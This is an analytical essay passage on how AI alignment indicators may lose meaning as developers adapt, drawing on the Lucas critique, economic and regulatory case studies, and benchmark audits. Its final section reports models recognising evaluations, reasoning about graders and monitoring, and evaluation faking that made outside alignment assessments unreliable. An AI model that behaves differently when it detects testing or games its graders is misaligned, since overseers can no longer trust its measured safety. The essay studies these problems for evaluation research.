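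Now suppose that each point of *x* earns the developer a reward *w*, perhaps through faster approval or extra sales. The developer can add *g* points by gaming, at a cost of g²/(2γ), and *i* points by improvement, at a cost of i². It chooses *g* and *i* to make the following as large as possible:

w(g + i) − g²/(2γ) − i²

It will push each kind of effort until one more point would cost as much as it earns. For gaming this happens when g/γ = w, and for improvement when 2i = w, so

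g = wγ and i = 0.5w

γ is the developer's gaming ability. It is high if the developer is good at gaming or has few scruples about it. Across developers, γ has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.75, and it is unrelated to *s* and *e*. These figures would hold if, for instance, three-quarters of developers had a γ of 0.5 and the rest had 2.5.

A developer can game the test without lying. Suppose *e* varies from one run of the test to the next, and a developer runs the test ten times and submits only the best result. The highest of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of *e* is 0.5, so this selection alone adds about 0.77 to the score.

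With the reward in place, real safety becomes s + 0.5w, while the indicator becomes

x = s + e + 0.5w + wγ

The covariance between safety and the indicator is still 1, because all developers improve by the same amount and gaming ability is unrelated to safety. But the variance of the indicator has grown to 1.25 + 0.75w², so the slope is 1/(1.25 + 0.75w²) and the correlation is the square root of the slope.

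| | No reward | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indicator | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Average safety predicted by the old line | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| True average safety | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slope of safety on the indicator | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Expected safety of a developer scoring 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

When *w* is 1, the average indicator rises by 1.5. A regulator using the old line would announce a safety gain of 1.2, but the true gain is 0.5. The regulator would also misjudge individual developers. A score of 1 used to be well above average and is now below it, so the expected safety of a developer with that score has fallen from 0.80 to 0.25. When *w* is 2, it rises back to 0.53 because average safety has risen to 1 and the indicator carries so little information that the best guess about any developer's safety stays fairly close to the average.

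### Why unequal gaming does the damage

In this example, the reward makes systems safer but the indicator less informative. The policy therefore helps a regulator who wants the average system to be safer, though less than the scores suggest, and hinders one who wants to find out which systems are safe.

A hospital group might buy only from developers that score above 2, and be too small a customer to affect anyone's incentives. If *s* and *e* follow normal distributions and gaming ability takes the two values given above, about 4 per cent of developers would qualify before the reward, with an average safety of 1.96. When *w* is 1, about 34 per cent would qualify, with an average safety of 1.20. The quarter of developers with high gaming ability would then make up nearly 60 per cent of those that qualify.

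The loss of information comes entirely from differences in gaming ability. If every developer had a γ of 1, all scores would still rise by 1.5 and real safety by 0.5, but the slope would stay at 0.80 and the correlation at 0.89. Only the intercept would change, moving expected safety from 0.8x to 0.8x − 0.7, and a regulator who had learned the size of the shift could subtract 0.7 from every estimate. Frankel and Kartik's model has no test noise, so if everyone in it had the same gaming ability, the indicator would reveal each person's type perfectly, however strong the incentive.

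In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) analyse this problem more generally. They distinguish a person's "natural action", what they would do if nobody judged them by it, from their gaming ability. As the stakes rise, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. In the worked example, the correlation between the indicator and gaming ability (γ) rises from 0 without a reward to 0.61 when *w* is 1 and 0.84 when *w* is 2, at which point the indicator is a much better guide to gaming ability than to safety.

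They also find that showing people's actions to additional observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. AI regulators should probably worry about this, because others are likely to use any official alignment score. If insurers, large customers and courts begin to rely on it, *w* rises and the regulator learns less from the score, even though its own rules haven't changed.

The slope falls for much the same reason as in Lucas's Phillips curve, where erratic policy adds variation unrelated to what sellers want to know. The regulator couldn't predict the fall from data collected before the reform, because wγ is zero for every developer when there is no reward. It could collect such data for decades without learning how much gaming ability varies. After the reform, it could re-estimate the line to find the new slope, but only if it could observe real safety.

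### When higher stakes make a score better

The result depends on gaming ability being unrelated to safety. Frankel and Kartik give examples in which gaming ability is probably related to the quality being measured. Sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, which makes the correlation negative. Students from richer families may have both better schooling and more help in preparing for tests, which makes the correlation positive.

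Among AI developers, safety and gaming ability could be positively or negatively correlated. A company whose researchers understand its models well may be better both at making them safe and at getting them through tests. A company in a hurry may neglect safety and train for the test instead. If *w* is 1 and the correlation between safety and gaming ability is 0.5, the correlation between safety and the indicator is 0.85, compared with 0.71 in the original example. If the first correlation is −0.5, the second is 0.53. The slope is 0.50 in all three cases, so a regulator couldn't use it to tell them apart. If the correlation between safety and gaming ability were above about 0.69, the indicator would be more informative than it was before the reward.

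Something like this happened in Brazil with the ENEM, a national exam that began as a measure of high-school quality. The country's selective federal universities started using it for admissions at different times from 2009, so similar students took the same exam with much more at stake in some states and years than in others. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) found that as the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public schools widened by about 10 per cent, with especially large gains at private schools whose curriculum was built around test preparation. Yet the correlation between scores and later success at university (staying enrolled and graduating) rose by roughly 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure.

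This is probably because much of the preparation wasn't gaming. Private school students did better across a wide range of skills, and they tended to gain most in the skills that better predicted university results. The study shows that higher stakes need not ruin an indicator, but expecting the same from alignment tests would be optimistic. The ENEM has 180 questions in four subjects and an essay, and much of what it tests is useful at university. Preparing for a small set of staged scenarios may teach a model little that carries over to ordinary use.

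In the worked example, the indicator can also get better if developers differ in how much they improve. So far the example has assumed that they all improve by 0.5w. If some respond much more than others, high scores will partly reflect greater real gains. Before the reward, the variance of safety was four times that of noise (1 against 0.25). If improvement and gaming are unrelated to each other and to *s* and *e*, the correlation rises when improvement adds more than four times as much variance as gaming, and falls when it adds less. The indicator can therefore get worse even if developers game somewhat less than they improve.

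Some responses are neither gaming in the ordinary sense nor improvement. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* points out that people may respond to a decision system in ways that correct its mistakes. If a test wrongly marks an AI model's honest answers as deceptive, and the developer rewrites those answers so that the test classifies them correctly, the score rises and becomes more accurate, but the system is no safer. The formal model has no term for this kind of response and would count it as gaming.

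It also assumes that every point earns the same reward. With a pass mark, a developer just below it would have a strong reason to game the score, and one far above it would have none. The slope would then change by different amounts at different scores, so a single corrected line would not describe the new relation.

Nobody has reliable figures to replace the invented ones. Researchers could get some by training a fixed family of AI models harder on a safety measure, by known amounts, and checking whether safety under attack rises as fast as the measure does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) proposes a test of this kind but lists it as future work. Until someone runs one, the model can show which quantities matter but can't predict how far any actual indicator will degrade.

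### How good is the analogy?

AI developers differ from the households and companies in Lucas's examples, partly because there are so few of them. Lucas averaged over many sellers, so their individual quirks cancelled out, whereas rules for the largest AI models cover a handful of companies. In one respect, the critique is stronger for these companies. Goodhart doubted that ordinary people understand policy well enough to respond as Lucas assumed. A large AI company can pay lawyers to study a rule before it takes effect and can lobby for a different one, so its response is likely to be quick and well informed.

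Having few developers also makes the damage harder to detect. With one system from each of five developers, the typical error in the estimated slope would be about 0.28 before the reward and 0.35 after it, if all the quantities are normally distributed, so a fall in the slope from 0.80 to 0.50 could easily go unnoticed. But a regulator watching five companies can send people to read their training records and question their staff, which nobody could do for millions of households. That makes Lucas's remedy of modelling the decision more practical.

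Such a model would have to include how the companies react to one another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game in which one company develops a general-purpose AI system, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue under terms they bargain over in advance. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can backfire. Well-chosen standards for both companies can lead to greater safety and better performance than regulating only one of them or neither, because each can count on the other to meet its standard. The worked example can't produce effects like these because every developer in it decides alone.

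A more serious difference is that economists could eventually see the outcomes they had tried to predict. Because the Bank knew how much money people held, Hacche could show that the M3 equation had failed, and forecasters could correct an intercept by looking at their recent errors. AI regulators have no comparable data on real safety, so they cannot tell from scores alone whether an indicator has become less reliable or more. When *w* is 1 in the worked example, they would see the average score rise by 1.5 and the variance of scores rise from 1.25 to 2. They would see the same changes if nobody had gamed the indicator and developers had made real safety improvements with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75. In that case the slope would be 0.88 and the correlation 0.94, both higher than before the reward.

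Regulators who use an indicator must assume some relation between it and safety. If nobody has measured that relation under the old policy, there is no estimate for a new policy to invalidate, and to that extent the Lucas critique doesn't literally apply. But regulators have even less reason to trust an assumption than an estimate, so in practice the lack of calibration strengthens Lucas's warning. It also makes his remedy much harder to carry out.

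A good theory can sometimes substitute for calibration. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) compares AI tests with crash tests for cars. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because they know which physical factors determine the result. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a good score on one set of questions puts no known limit on the risk elsewhere. Test designers also don't always go back to check their tests. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), several designers of AI safety benchmarks said they worried about Goodhart's law and leaked test material, but only one reported updating his benchmark regularly.

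Developers also build the model that the regulator measures. A bank under the old cartel could decide how to attract deposits, but it had no control over how the Bank of England defined and counted M3. An AI developer shapes nearly everything about how its model behaves in a test, and can change that behavior within a few weeks by further training. This control strengthens Lucas's argument because it gives developers more ways to respond to a rule. It makes both gaming and improvement easier, so it does not make gaming the more likely of the two.

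It also means that there may never have been a period without incentives. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) observes that benchmarks continuously influence how developers train and fine-tune their models. Companies want good results for their reputation and sales, whether or not any law refers to the benchmarks. If *w* was already 1 before a new law raised it to 2, the slope would fall from 0.50 to 0.24, slightly less than the drop from 0.80 to 0.50. This makes the critique weaker as a warning about future legislation, because today's data already reflect some of the damage.

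The last difference, evaluation awareness, has no counterpart in monetary economics. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) reports experiments in which models' measured safety changed when they processed signs that they were being evaluated. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the developer responds to an incentive that the regulator created, whereas the model may be acting on goals that neither of them knows about.

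Suppose that recognising the test adds a further amount to each model's score, unrelated to *s* and *e* and with a variance of 0.5 across models. The slope would then be 1/1.75, or 0.57, before anyone had offered a reward. This is another reason to distrust alignment indicators, but the Lucas critique doesn't explain it, because no rule has changed. The critique applies again if training models to pass tests also makes them better at recognising tests, because the amount added would then grow with *w*. To follow Lucas's advice, a regulator would have to model the AI system's behaviour as well as the developer's decisions.

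## How often have such correlations broken in other fields?

Nobody has worked out how often correlations break when rules change. The best-studied cases range from relationships that barely moved to ones that failed within two years. Lucas's argument gives a reason to expect some change, but the change may be too small to matter. Lucas and Thomas Sargent accepted this, writing in a passage quoted in Rudebusch's *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002) that whether a model is structural is an "empirical, not theoretical" question. The worked example used invented figures, but researchers in macroeconomics, mortgage lending, car regulation and schools have real ones.

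### Macroeconomics

Economists argued for years about whether any evidence supported the Lucas critique. Stanley Fischer, then at MIT, complained that it had triumphed without detailed empirical support. Lucas wrote to him in 1981 that there was "a mountain of evidence", and Fischer replied that his evidence consisted of "examples, not empirical demonstrations" (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017, *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*).

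For *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) built a database of all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper. They recorded what evidence each article presented and found virtually none that supported the critique. They concluded that numerous studies had refuted it for particular relations. These studies typically found a case in which policy had clearly changed and checked whether the relation had changed with it. One of their examples of a relation that had not changed was the demand for money in Britain, although the Bank of England's own forecasts of broad money had failed badly by 1974.

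The survey shows that economists had accepted the critique mostly on theoretical grounds. The survey is weaker evidence that relations are usually stable, because most papers that cited Lucas contained no tests, and the tests in the others may have been poor at detecting breaks.

The Phillips curve was the relation economists most wanted to check. The Princeton economist Alan Blinder used data from 1955 to 1987 to fit equations that predicted American inflation from recent past inflation. If people had changed how they formed expectations during the inflation of the 1970s, the weights on past inflation should have shifted. He found no statistically significant change.

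Olivier Blanchard studied a sharper change of policy. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, stopped targeting interest rates and began targeting the money supply to bring inflation down. Blanchard took a Phillips curve from a commercial forecasting model, as estimated in 1978, and re-estimated it with one more year of data at a time. The coefficients hardly moved. In his 1984 paper he reported little evidence that the policy change had directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982.

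He did the same with an equation for the term structure of interest rates, which links long-term rates to short-term ones. He found that expectations appeared to have changed and that the relation was "very much" subject to the Lucas critique. The results probably differed because different people were making the decisions. A bond trader who misjudges the central bank loses money the same day. Employers and unions often fix wages for a year or more, and few would have followed a change in the Federal Reserve's operating methods.

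Goutsmedt and colleagues report that Blanchard saw two possible explanations for the stable Phillips curve. People might have kept forming expectations in the old way, in which case the relation would last only until they adjusted. Or expectations might never have mattered much for wages, in which case it would survive many changes of policy.

Larger changes of regime seem to have had clearer effects. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used annual data going back to 1857 for Britain and 1892 for the United States, and found sizeable shifts in wage equations when the behaviour of price inflation changed. The two main shifts came when countries abandoned the classical gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s. Under both systems, a link to gold had limited how far inflation could drift. It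 is hard to be sure that the monetary regime caused the shifts, though, since a world war began in 1914 and oil prices quadrupled soon after Bretton Woods ended.

### Were the tests able to find a break?

Most of the reassuring results are failures to detect a change, so a lot depends on how likely the tests were to detect one. Rudebusch examined this by simulating an economy in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule, so that the Lucas critique is true by construction. He ran the simulation for 120 quarters under a rule like the Federal Reserve's before 1980 and for another 120 under a rule like its later one. He then fitted the usual backward-looking equations to the simulated data and applied a Chow test, which compares how well one equation fits the whole period with how well separate equations fit the two halves.

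He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of rules and models. A test set to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time found a break in a median of 6 per cent of the samples, and in only about 16 per cent even in the most favourable case.

The equations may have hardly changed, or they may have changed without the test detecting it. Rudebusch favoured the first explanation, because the average coefficients and the economy's predicted response to a shock differed little from one rule to another in his simulations. He also pointed out that the same kind of test had detected changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour. However, his result depended on how strongly spending responds to interest rates. When he roughly doubled that response, the test found breaks more often, though still less than half the time.

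Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, defended the other interpretation. A Chow test assumes that an equation's random errors are equally large before and after the change. In their simulations, the new policy also made the economy less volatile, and the typical error in the output and inflation equations fell by more than half. The larger errors from the early years dominate the comparison and make a real change in the coefficients hard to detect. Lubik and Surico corrected for this and compared the corrected and uncorrected tests over 20,000 simulated histories.

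| Simulated change in policy | Breaks found in output equation: standard test | Corrected test | Breaks found in inflation equation: standard test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a weak response to inflation to a strong one | 3% | 17% | 9% | 45% |
| From a strong response to a stronger one | 6% | 16% | 10% | 23% |
| From weak to strong, with about twice as much data | 3% | 12% | 19% | 78% |

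The relation had changed in every row. The standard test detected the break in the output equation about as often as it would have given a false positive without a break. The corrected test did much better for inflation, especially with more data, but still missed most breaks in output.

Part of the disagreement is about how much policy changed. Some estimates imply that before 1979 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by less than one percentage point for each extra point of inflation. In models of this type, such a weak response leaves inflation without a firm anchor. Rudebusch's method required a stable economy, so he adjusted those estimates upwards. Lubik and Surico kept the weak response, which made the reform more drastic. The second row of the table describes a change between two stable rules, where there is much less for the corrected test to detect.

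When Lubik and Surico applied both tests to actual American data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test found no break in output or inflation, and the corrected one found breaks in both. They estimated that inflation broke in the second quarter of 1981 and output in the second quarter of 1983. If those dates are right, Blanchard had very little data from after the breaks, and his stable Phillips curve is mainly evidence about the first year or two. But a break at about the right time could have other causes, and Lubik and Surico acknowledge that their results depend on the model they chose.

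The macroeconomic record therefore doesn't support the strong version of the critique, which says that any policy change breaks the old equations. But it is also weaker evidence that the equations are stable than the number of reassuring studies suggests. A regulator who checks an alignment indicator a year after a reform and finds no significant change should be similarly cautious about concluding that the indicator is still reliable. The tests in Lubik and Surico's main simulations had 143 quarters of data, and no AI regulator will have a comparable amount for a long time.

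### Mortgage default models

A bank's credit scoring model is closer to an alignment indicator than the Phillips curve is. It uses a few measurable facts about each borrower to predict whether the borrower will stop paying, which nobody can observe yet. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines what happened to such predictions in the American market for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records.

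Between 1997 and 2006, the share of these loans that lenders sold to investors, a practice known as securitisation, rose from about 30 per cent to almost 85 per cent. A lender that keeps a loan has reason to find out whatever it can about the borrower. Some of this is hard information, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Some is soft information that a loan officer learns by asking questions, such as that the borrower's job is at risk or that the appraiser has overstated the house's value. Investors can check the hard information but not the soft, so they don't pay extra for loans backed by soft information, and a lender that expects to sell a loan can't recover the cost of collecting it.

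Suppose two applicants with the same credit score want the same loan, and one is about to lose her job. In 1998 the lender would probably have found out and turned her down, so its records would contain only the other applicant, who repaid. A statistician studying many such cases would conclude that borrowers with this score are fairly safe. By 2005 the lender was approving both applicants, and people with the same score were defaulting more often.

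Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict how many loans made from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years. The model predicted too few defaults for every year's loans, and the error grew as securitisation spread. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 per cent defaulted, while the model predicted about 6 per cent. For loans made in 2006, the prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low.

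The errors were largest where soft information had mattered most. They were larger for borrowers with low credit scores, for those who borrowed a large share of the house price and, from 2003 onwards, for loans with little documentation of income and assets. This is good evidence for the explanation, since a general economic slump would not obviously produce the same pattern. When the three economists used low-documentation loans from the late 1990s to predict defaults on similar loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation had spread very far, the average error was close to zero.

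Falling house prices, the obvious rival explanation, clearly contributed to the model's errors on loans made after 2004. They can't explain its errors on earlier loans, because national house prices did not fall in the two years after those loans were made. Rajan and colleagues re-estimated the model with each additional year of loans, then also gave it the actual change in house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known.

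| Average underprediction of defaults | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
| Model re-estimated with all earlier years | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Re-estimated, with future house prices known | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |

Re-estimation removed less than half of the error. Even that overstates how much it could have helped in 2005, because nobody could have known then how many of the 2004 loans would default within two years. Standard & Poor's, one of the agencies that rated securities backed by these loans, raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 per cent in November 2007, after the crisis had begun.

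The last row of the table shows the part of the error that changed incentives might explain. It is still large, but it isn't a clean estimate of their effect. Default models have also failed in periods when investors bought hardly any such loans from private lenders, so the models must also fail for other reasons.

The three economists also considered whether borrowers had gamed their credit scores. If they had, the scores should have dropped again soon after the loan. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, the opposite of what would explain the pattern of errors. The credit score itself seems to have remained a sound measure, but it was no longer accompanied by the same unrecorded checking. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), puts more weight on lenders choosing loans that looked good on the reported characteristics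 even when unreported ones were bad.

The worked example leaves out this way of breaking a correlation, since its developers could add gaming or improvement but never dropped anything they already did. AI developers could do the same as the lenders. A company's staff might spend three weeks informally trying out each new model and delay its release if something seems wrong. If a law then makes release depend on a published test, the company may decide that the three weeks are no longer worth the money. Its score would be as honest as before, but a model with a given score would now be less safe.

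### Car emissions

In 2009 the European Union set binding limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. Officials measured compliance with an older laboratory test cycle, which gave manufacturers a good deal of freedom in preparing the car. They could pump up the tyres, charge the battery beforehand and choose favourable conditions for measuring the car's resistance to motion.

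The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers and leasing companies in a series of reports called *From Laboratory to Road*. Cars emitted about 8 per cent more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 39 per cent more in 2017. Over the same period the official average fell by about 30 per cent, from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 119. Applying the gap to both figures gives a fall on the road of about 10 per cent, from roughly 184 grams to 165.

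Drivers who log their fuel aren't typical, which might bias the gap in any one year but would not easily explain why it grew so much. Manufacturers already had a voluntary target when the gap began growing, before 2009, and several countries already taxed cars by their official emissions. The gap grew faster after 2009. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) likewise found that gaming of fuel ratings increased sharply after the policy reforms. It also estimated that gaming benefited car buyers on balance, because it was cheaper than better engines and kept prices down, though this benefit to buyers did not help the climate.

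From 2017 the EU phased in a new test procedure that is longer, faster and stricter about preparation. The new test clearly brought the official figures closer to real driving. However, a later ICCT analysis of German drivers' records found that the gap between the two grew from about 8 per cent for cars registered in 2018 to about 14 per cent for those registered in 2022. Incentives may account for the timing. The EU used manufacturers' 2020 results to convert the old limits into new ones, so until then a high result under the new test could give a company a looser limit. After that, companies benefited only from low results.

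### School tests

Education researchers can detect gaming unusually directly, because pupils often take one test that has consequences and another that has none. In the early 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding or penalising schools according to their results on a new state test. Samples of Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carried no consequences for their schools.

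Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, compared scores on the state test with scores on the federal test. In fourth-grade reading, state scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, a very large gain for two years. Scores on the federal test did not rise. In mathematics, both sets of scores rose between 1992 and 1996, but the state gains were roughly four times as large.

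The two tests didn't cover exactly the same material, so some difference would be reasonable even if teachers had done nothing but teach well. That could explain part of the difference in mathematics, but it is a poor explanation for reading, where an improvement of that size should have shown up on almost any sensible test. In a 1996 survey by Koretz, Barron and two colleagues for the research organisation RAND, Kentucky teachers tended to credit the gains more to practice tests and familiarity with the exam than to a broad improvement in what pupils knew.

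Scores on Brazil's university entrance exam became better predictors of success at university as the stakes rose. This seems to contradict Koretz and Barron's finding, but the two studies measured different things. Koretz and Barron examined whether average scores rose by more than average learning, while Reyes and colleagues examined whether high scorers still did better than low scorers later on. If everyone games an exam equally, the average is inflated but the correlation doesn't weaken, so the same exam could show both results. An AI regulator would need to know whether it was relying on the average or the correlation. Inflated averages would ruin a claim that models are getting safer every year, but might do little harm to a ranking of this year's models.

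### Why some relations broke and others held

In all the large breaks, the people making the decisions had a lot at stake. Edmond Malinvaud, a French economist sceptical of the critique, argued that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly. The October 1979 reform affected most workers and shopkeepers indirectly, if at all. Mortgage lenders, by contrast, profited from each loan they sold. Car makers eventually faced an EU penalty of €95 per car for each gram over the limit, so a company that sold a million cars and missed its limit by 10 grams would owe €950 million.

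Stakes alone can't explain the differences, because Brazilian students also had a great deal to gain. The difficulty of gaming a measure, relative to making real improvements, probably matters as much. Overinflating a test car's tyres takes almost no effort, while developing a more efficient engine takes years. Drilling pupils on the format of one exam is easier than teaching them to read better. The lenders had an even stronger temptation, since dropping their soft checks saved them money. In Brazil, by contrast, much of the preparation was also useful learning. The equivalent question for an alignment test is whether a developer can raise the score more easily by training on scenarios that resemble the test than by making the model behave well in general.

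People also need time to adapt. Bond markets responded to the Federal Reserve quickly, Kentucky's test scores diverged within two years, and the gap in car emissions grew for well over a decade. The mortgage errors grew with each new year of loans. An early check can therefore make an indicator look safer than it is. AI companies can probably adapt faster than car makers, which must design and build a new vehicle before much changes.

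An independent measure does not by itself prevent a correlation from breaking. Federal test results were available in Kentucky throughout, and the ICCT was publishing its reports while the gap in car emissions was still growing. But researchers could estimate the size of these breaks only because somebody had been recording fuel use, reading ability or missed payments for other reasons. The mortgage data also arrived two years late, after lenders had made millions more loans.

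The need for such data also limits what anyone can infer about how often correlations break, because fields where nobody records the real outcome are left out. Researchers examined car emissions and Kentucky's scores partly because they already suspected a problem, and selecting cases this way makes breaks look more common than they are. Macroeconomists tested standard equations whether or not they looked suspicious, but their tests missed many breaks and so understated how often they occur. Regulators therefore cannot use these cases to calculate the chance that a particular alignment indicator will fail.

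## Have alignment indicators already lost their meaning as developers adapted?

Nobody can yet answer this question directly. A clean test would measure how well one alignment indicator, such as the rate of unauthorised actions in a fixed set of staged tasks, predicted the behaviour of many models in actual use, both before and after a law or company rule attached consequences to the indicator. It would also need a comparison group of models whose developers faced no new consequences, because AI models change every few months for many other reasons.

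No one appears to have published a study of whether alignment indicators have lost their meaning as developers adapted. Few rules have attached consequences to these indicators for long, and hardly anyone measures real safety. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it. So there is little evidence about whether the tests remain accurate once models are in use.

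Even the starting relation between scores and harm is mostly unknown. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on simple pass or fail rates. Such rates leave out how often users make each kind of request. In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those for hateful or toxic content, which users request more often. Adjusted for how common each kind of request is, the paper's formula gives about 1.1 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 6.9 for hateful content, a sixfold difference between two scores less than three points apart. The calculation assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the test ones.

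No item in this table has all three features of a clean test, so the evidence about adaptation is indirect. It suggests that alignment tests have become harder to interpret but can still produce results unfavorable to a developer.

| Evidence | Concerns alignment? | Compares behaviour with and without consequences? | Includes behaviour outside tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of coding benchmarks | No, capability | No | No |
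| Evaluation awareness | Yes | No | Partly, through replays of real tasks |
| Models trained against written rules | Indirectly | Yes, in simulation | No |
| The incidents of July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| New tests that a model has not trained on | Yes | No | No |
| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | No | No |

### Coding benchmarks

The best-documented case of a benchmark losing its meaning is SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming ability with 500 problems taken from real faults in public software. A model receives a description of a fault and the surrounding code, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests hidden from it. No law depends on the result, but developers routinely advertised their scores when they released new models.

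OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two defects. One is contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. OpenAI had one model question three others, from three companies, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each of the three sometimes reproduced the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem. A model that has memorized the fix can pass without the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

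Contamination is developer adaptation if a company trains on test material, or neglects to filter it out, because the score matters. The audit showed that the models had seen the material, but not why. The test problems come from public code that many developers use for training, so some contamination would probably have occurred even if nobody had cared about the benchmark.

The other defect was faulty test items. OpenAI selected 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. These faults had been there from the start and had nothing to do with anyone's incentives, so they are not evidence for the Lucas critique.

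The two defects interact, though. About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent. The best published score had reached 80.9 per cent. Near that ceiling, further gains come mostly from information about what the faulty tests require, and OpenAI found evidence that models previously exposed to the problems were more likely to succeed because they had this information. It concluded that improvements increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on it.

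OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The earlier audit had found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix, so the case against it rests mainly on the broken tasks.

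The best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, ending above the share of tasks that work properly. Some of the excess must come from tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. But OpenAI's automated review found this fault in only 4.1 per cent of tasks, while the excess is about 8 points by its count of broken tasks. OpenAI's engineers found the fault in 9.4 per cent, while the excess by their count is about 14 points. Models therefore probably passed some tasks by meeting requirements they hadn't been given. They may have guessed well from the surrounding code or remembered something, and the published figures don't show which.

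Benchmarks can also stop being useful because models have improved. Once nearly every model passes, the score no longer distinguishes between them, even if every gain was real. *EvalSafetyGap* cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated in this way, but warns that saturation alone does not show what caused it. OpenAI has retired two of its own tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them.

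These audits apply to alignment indicators only by analogy. They show that a respected measure can lose most of its usefulness within about 18 months of release, and that incentives may explain only part of the loss. Many alignment tests are private, which makes contamination less likely, but developers often write both the tests and the training material.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that can tell when it is being tested can pass an alignment test without having seen it before. Developers now report on this in system cards, which document a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did. It also reported significant rates of awareness and of reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, and said the model did not always put them into words.

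OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in replays of ordinary programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of evaluation 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its staged scenarios. Astra voiced awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6 per cent. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

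*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that another outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested that the results were unreliable. A regulator that required a verdict from every evaluator would have received one of very little value in this case.

The rates depend heavily on the test, so a rise from one system card to the next may mean only that the scenarios changed. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a common procedure for measuring how well models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is. Most published figures also count only the awareness that models express in writing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates of voiced awareness in its tests, but treats them as a lower bound.

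This can happen without developers intending it. Larger models notice more, including the small implausibilities that make a scenario look staged, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that awareness grows with model size. Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for responses that score well, may add to the problem. If every training task is graded, a model can benefit from working out what the grader rewards. During Astra's training, OpenAI saw a slight increase in reasoning about grading, rewards and monitoring, which varied across sets of training tasks.

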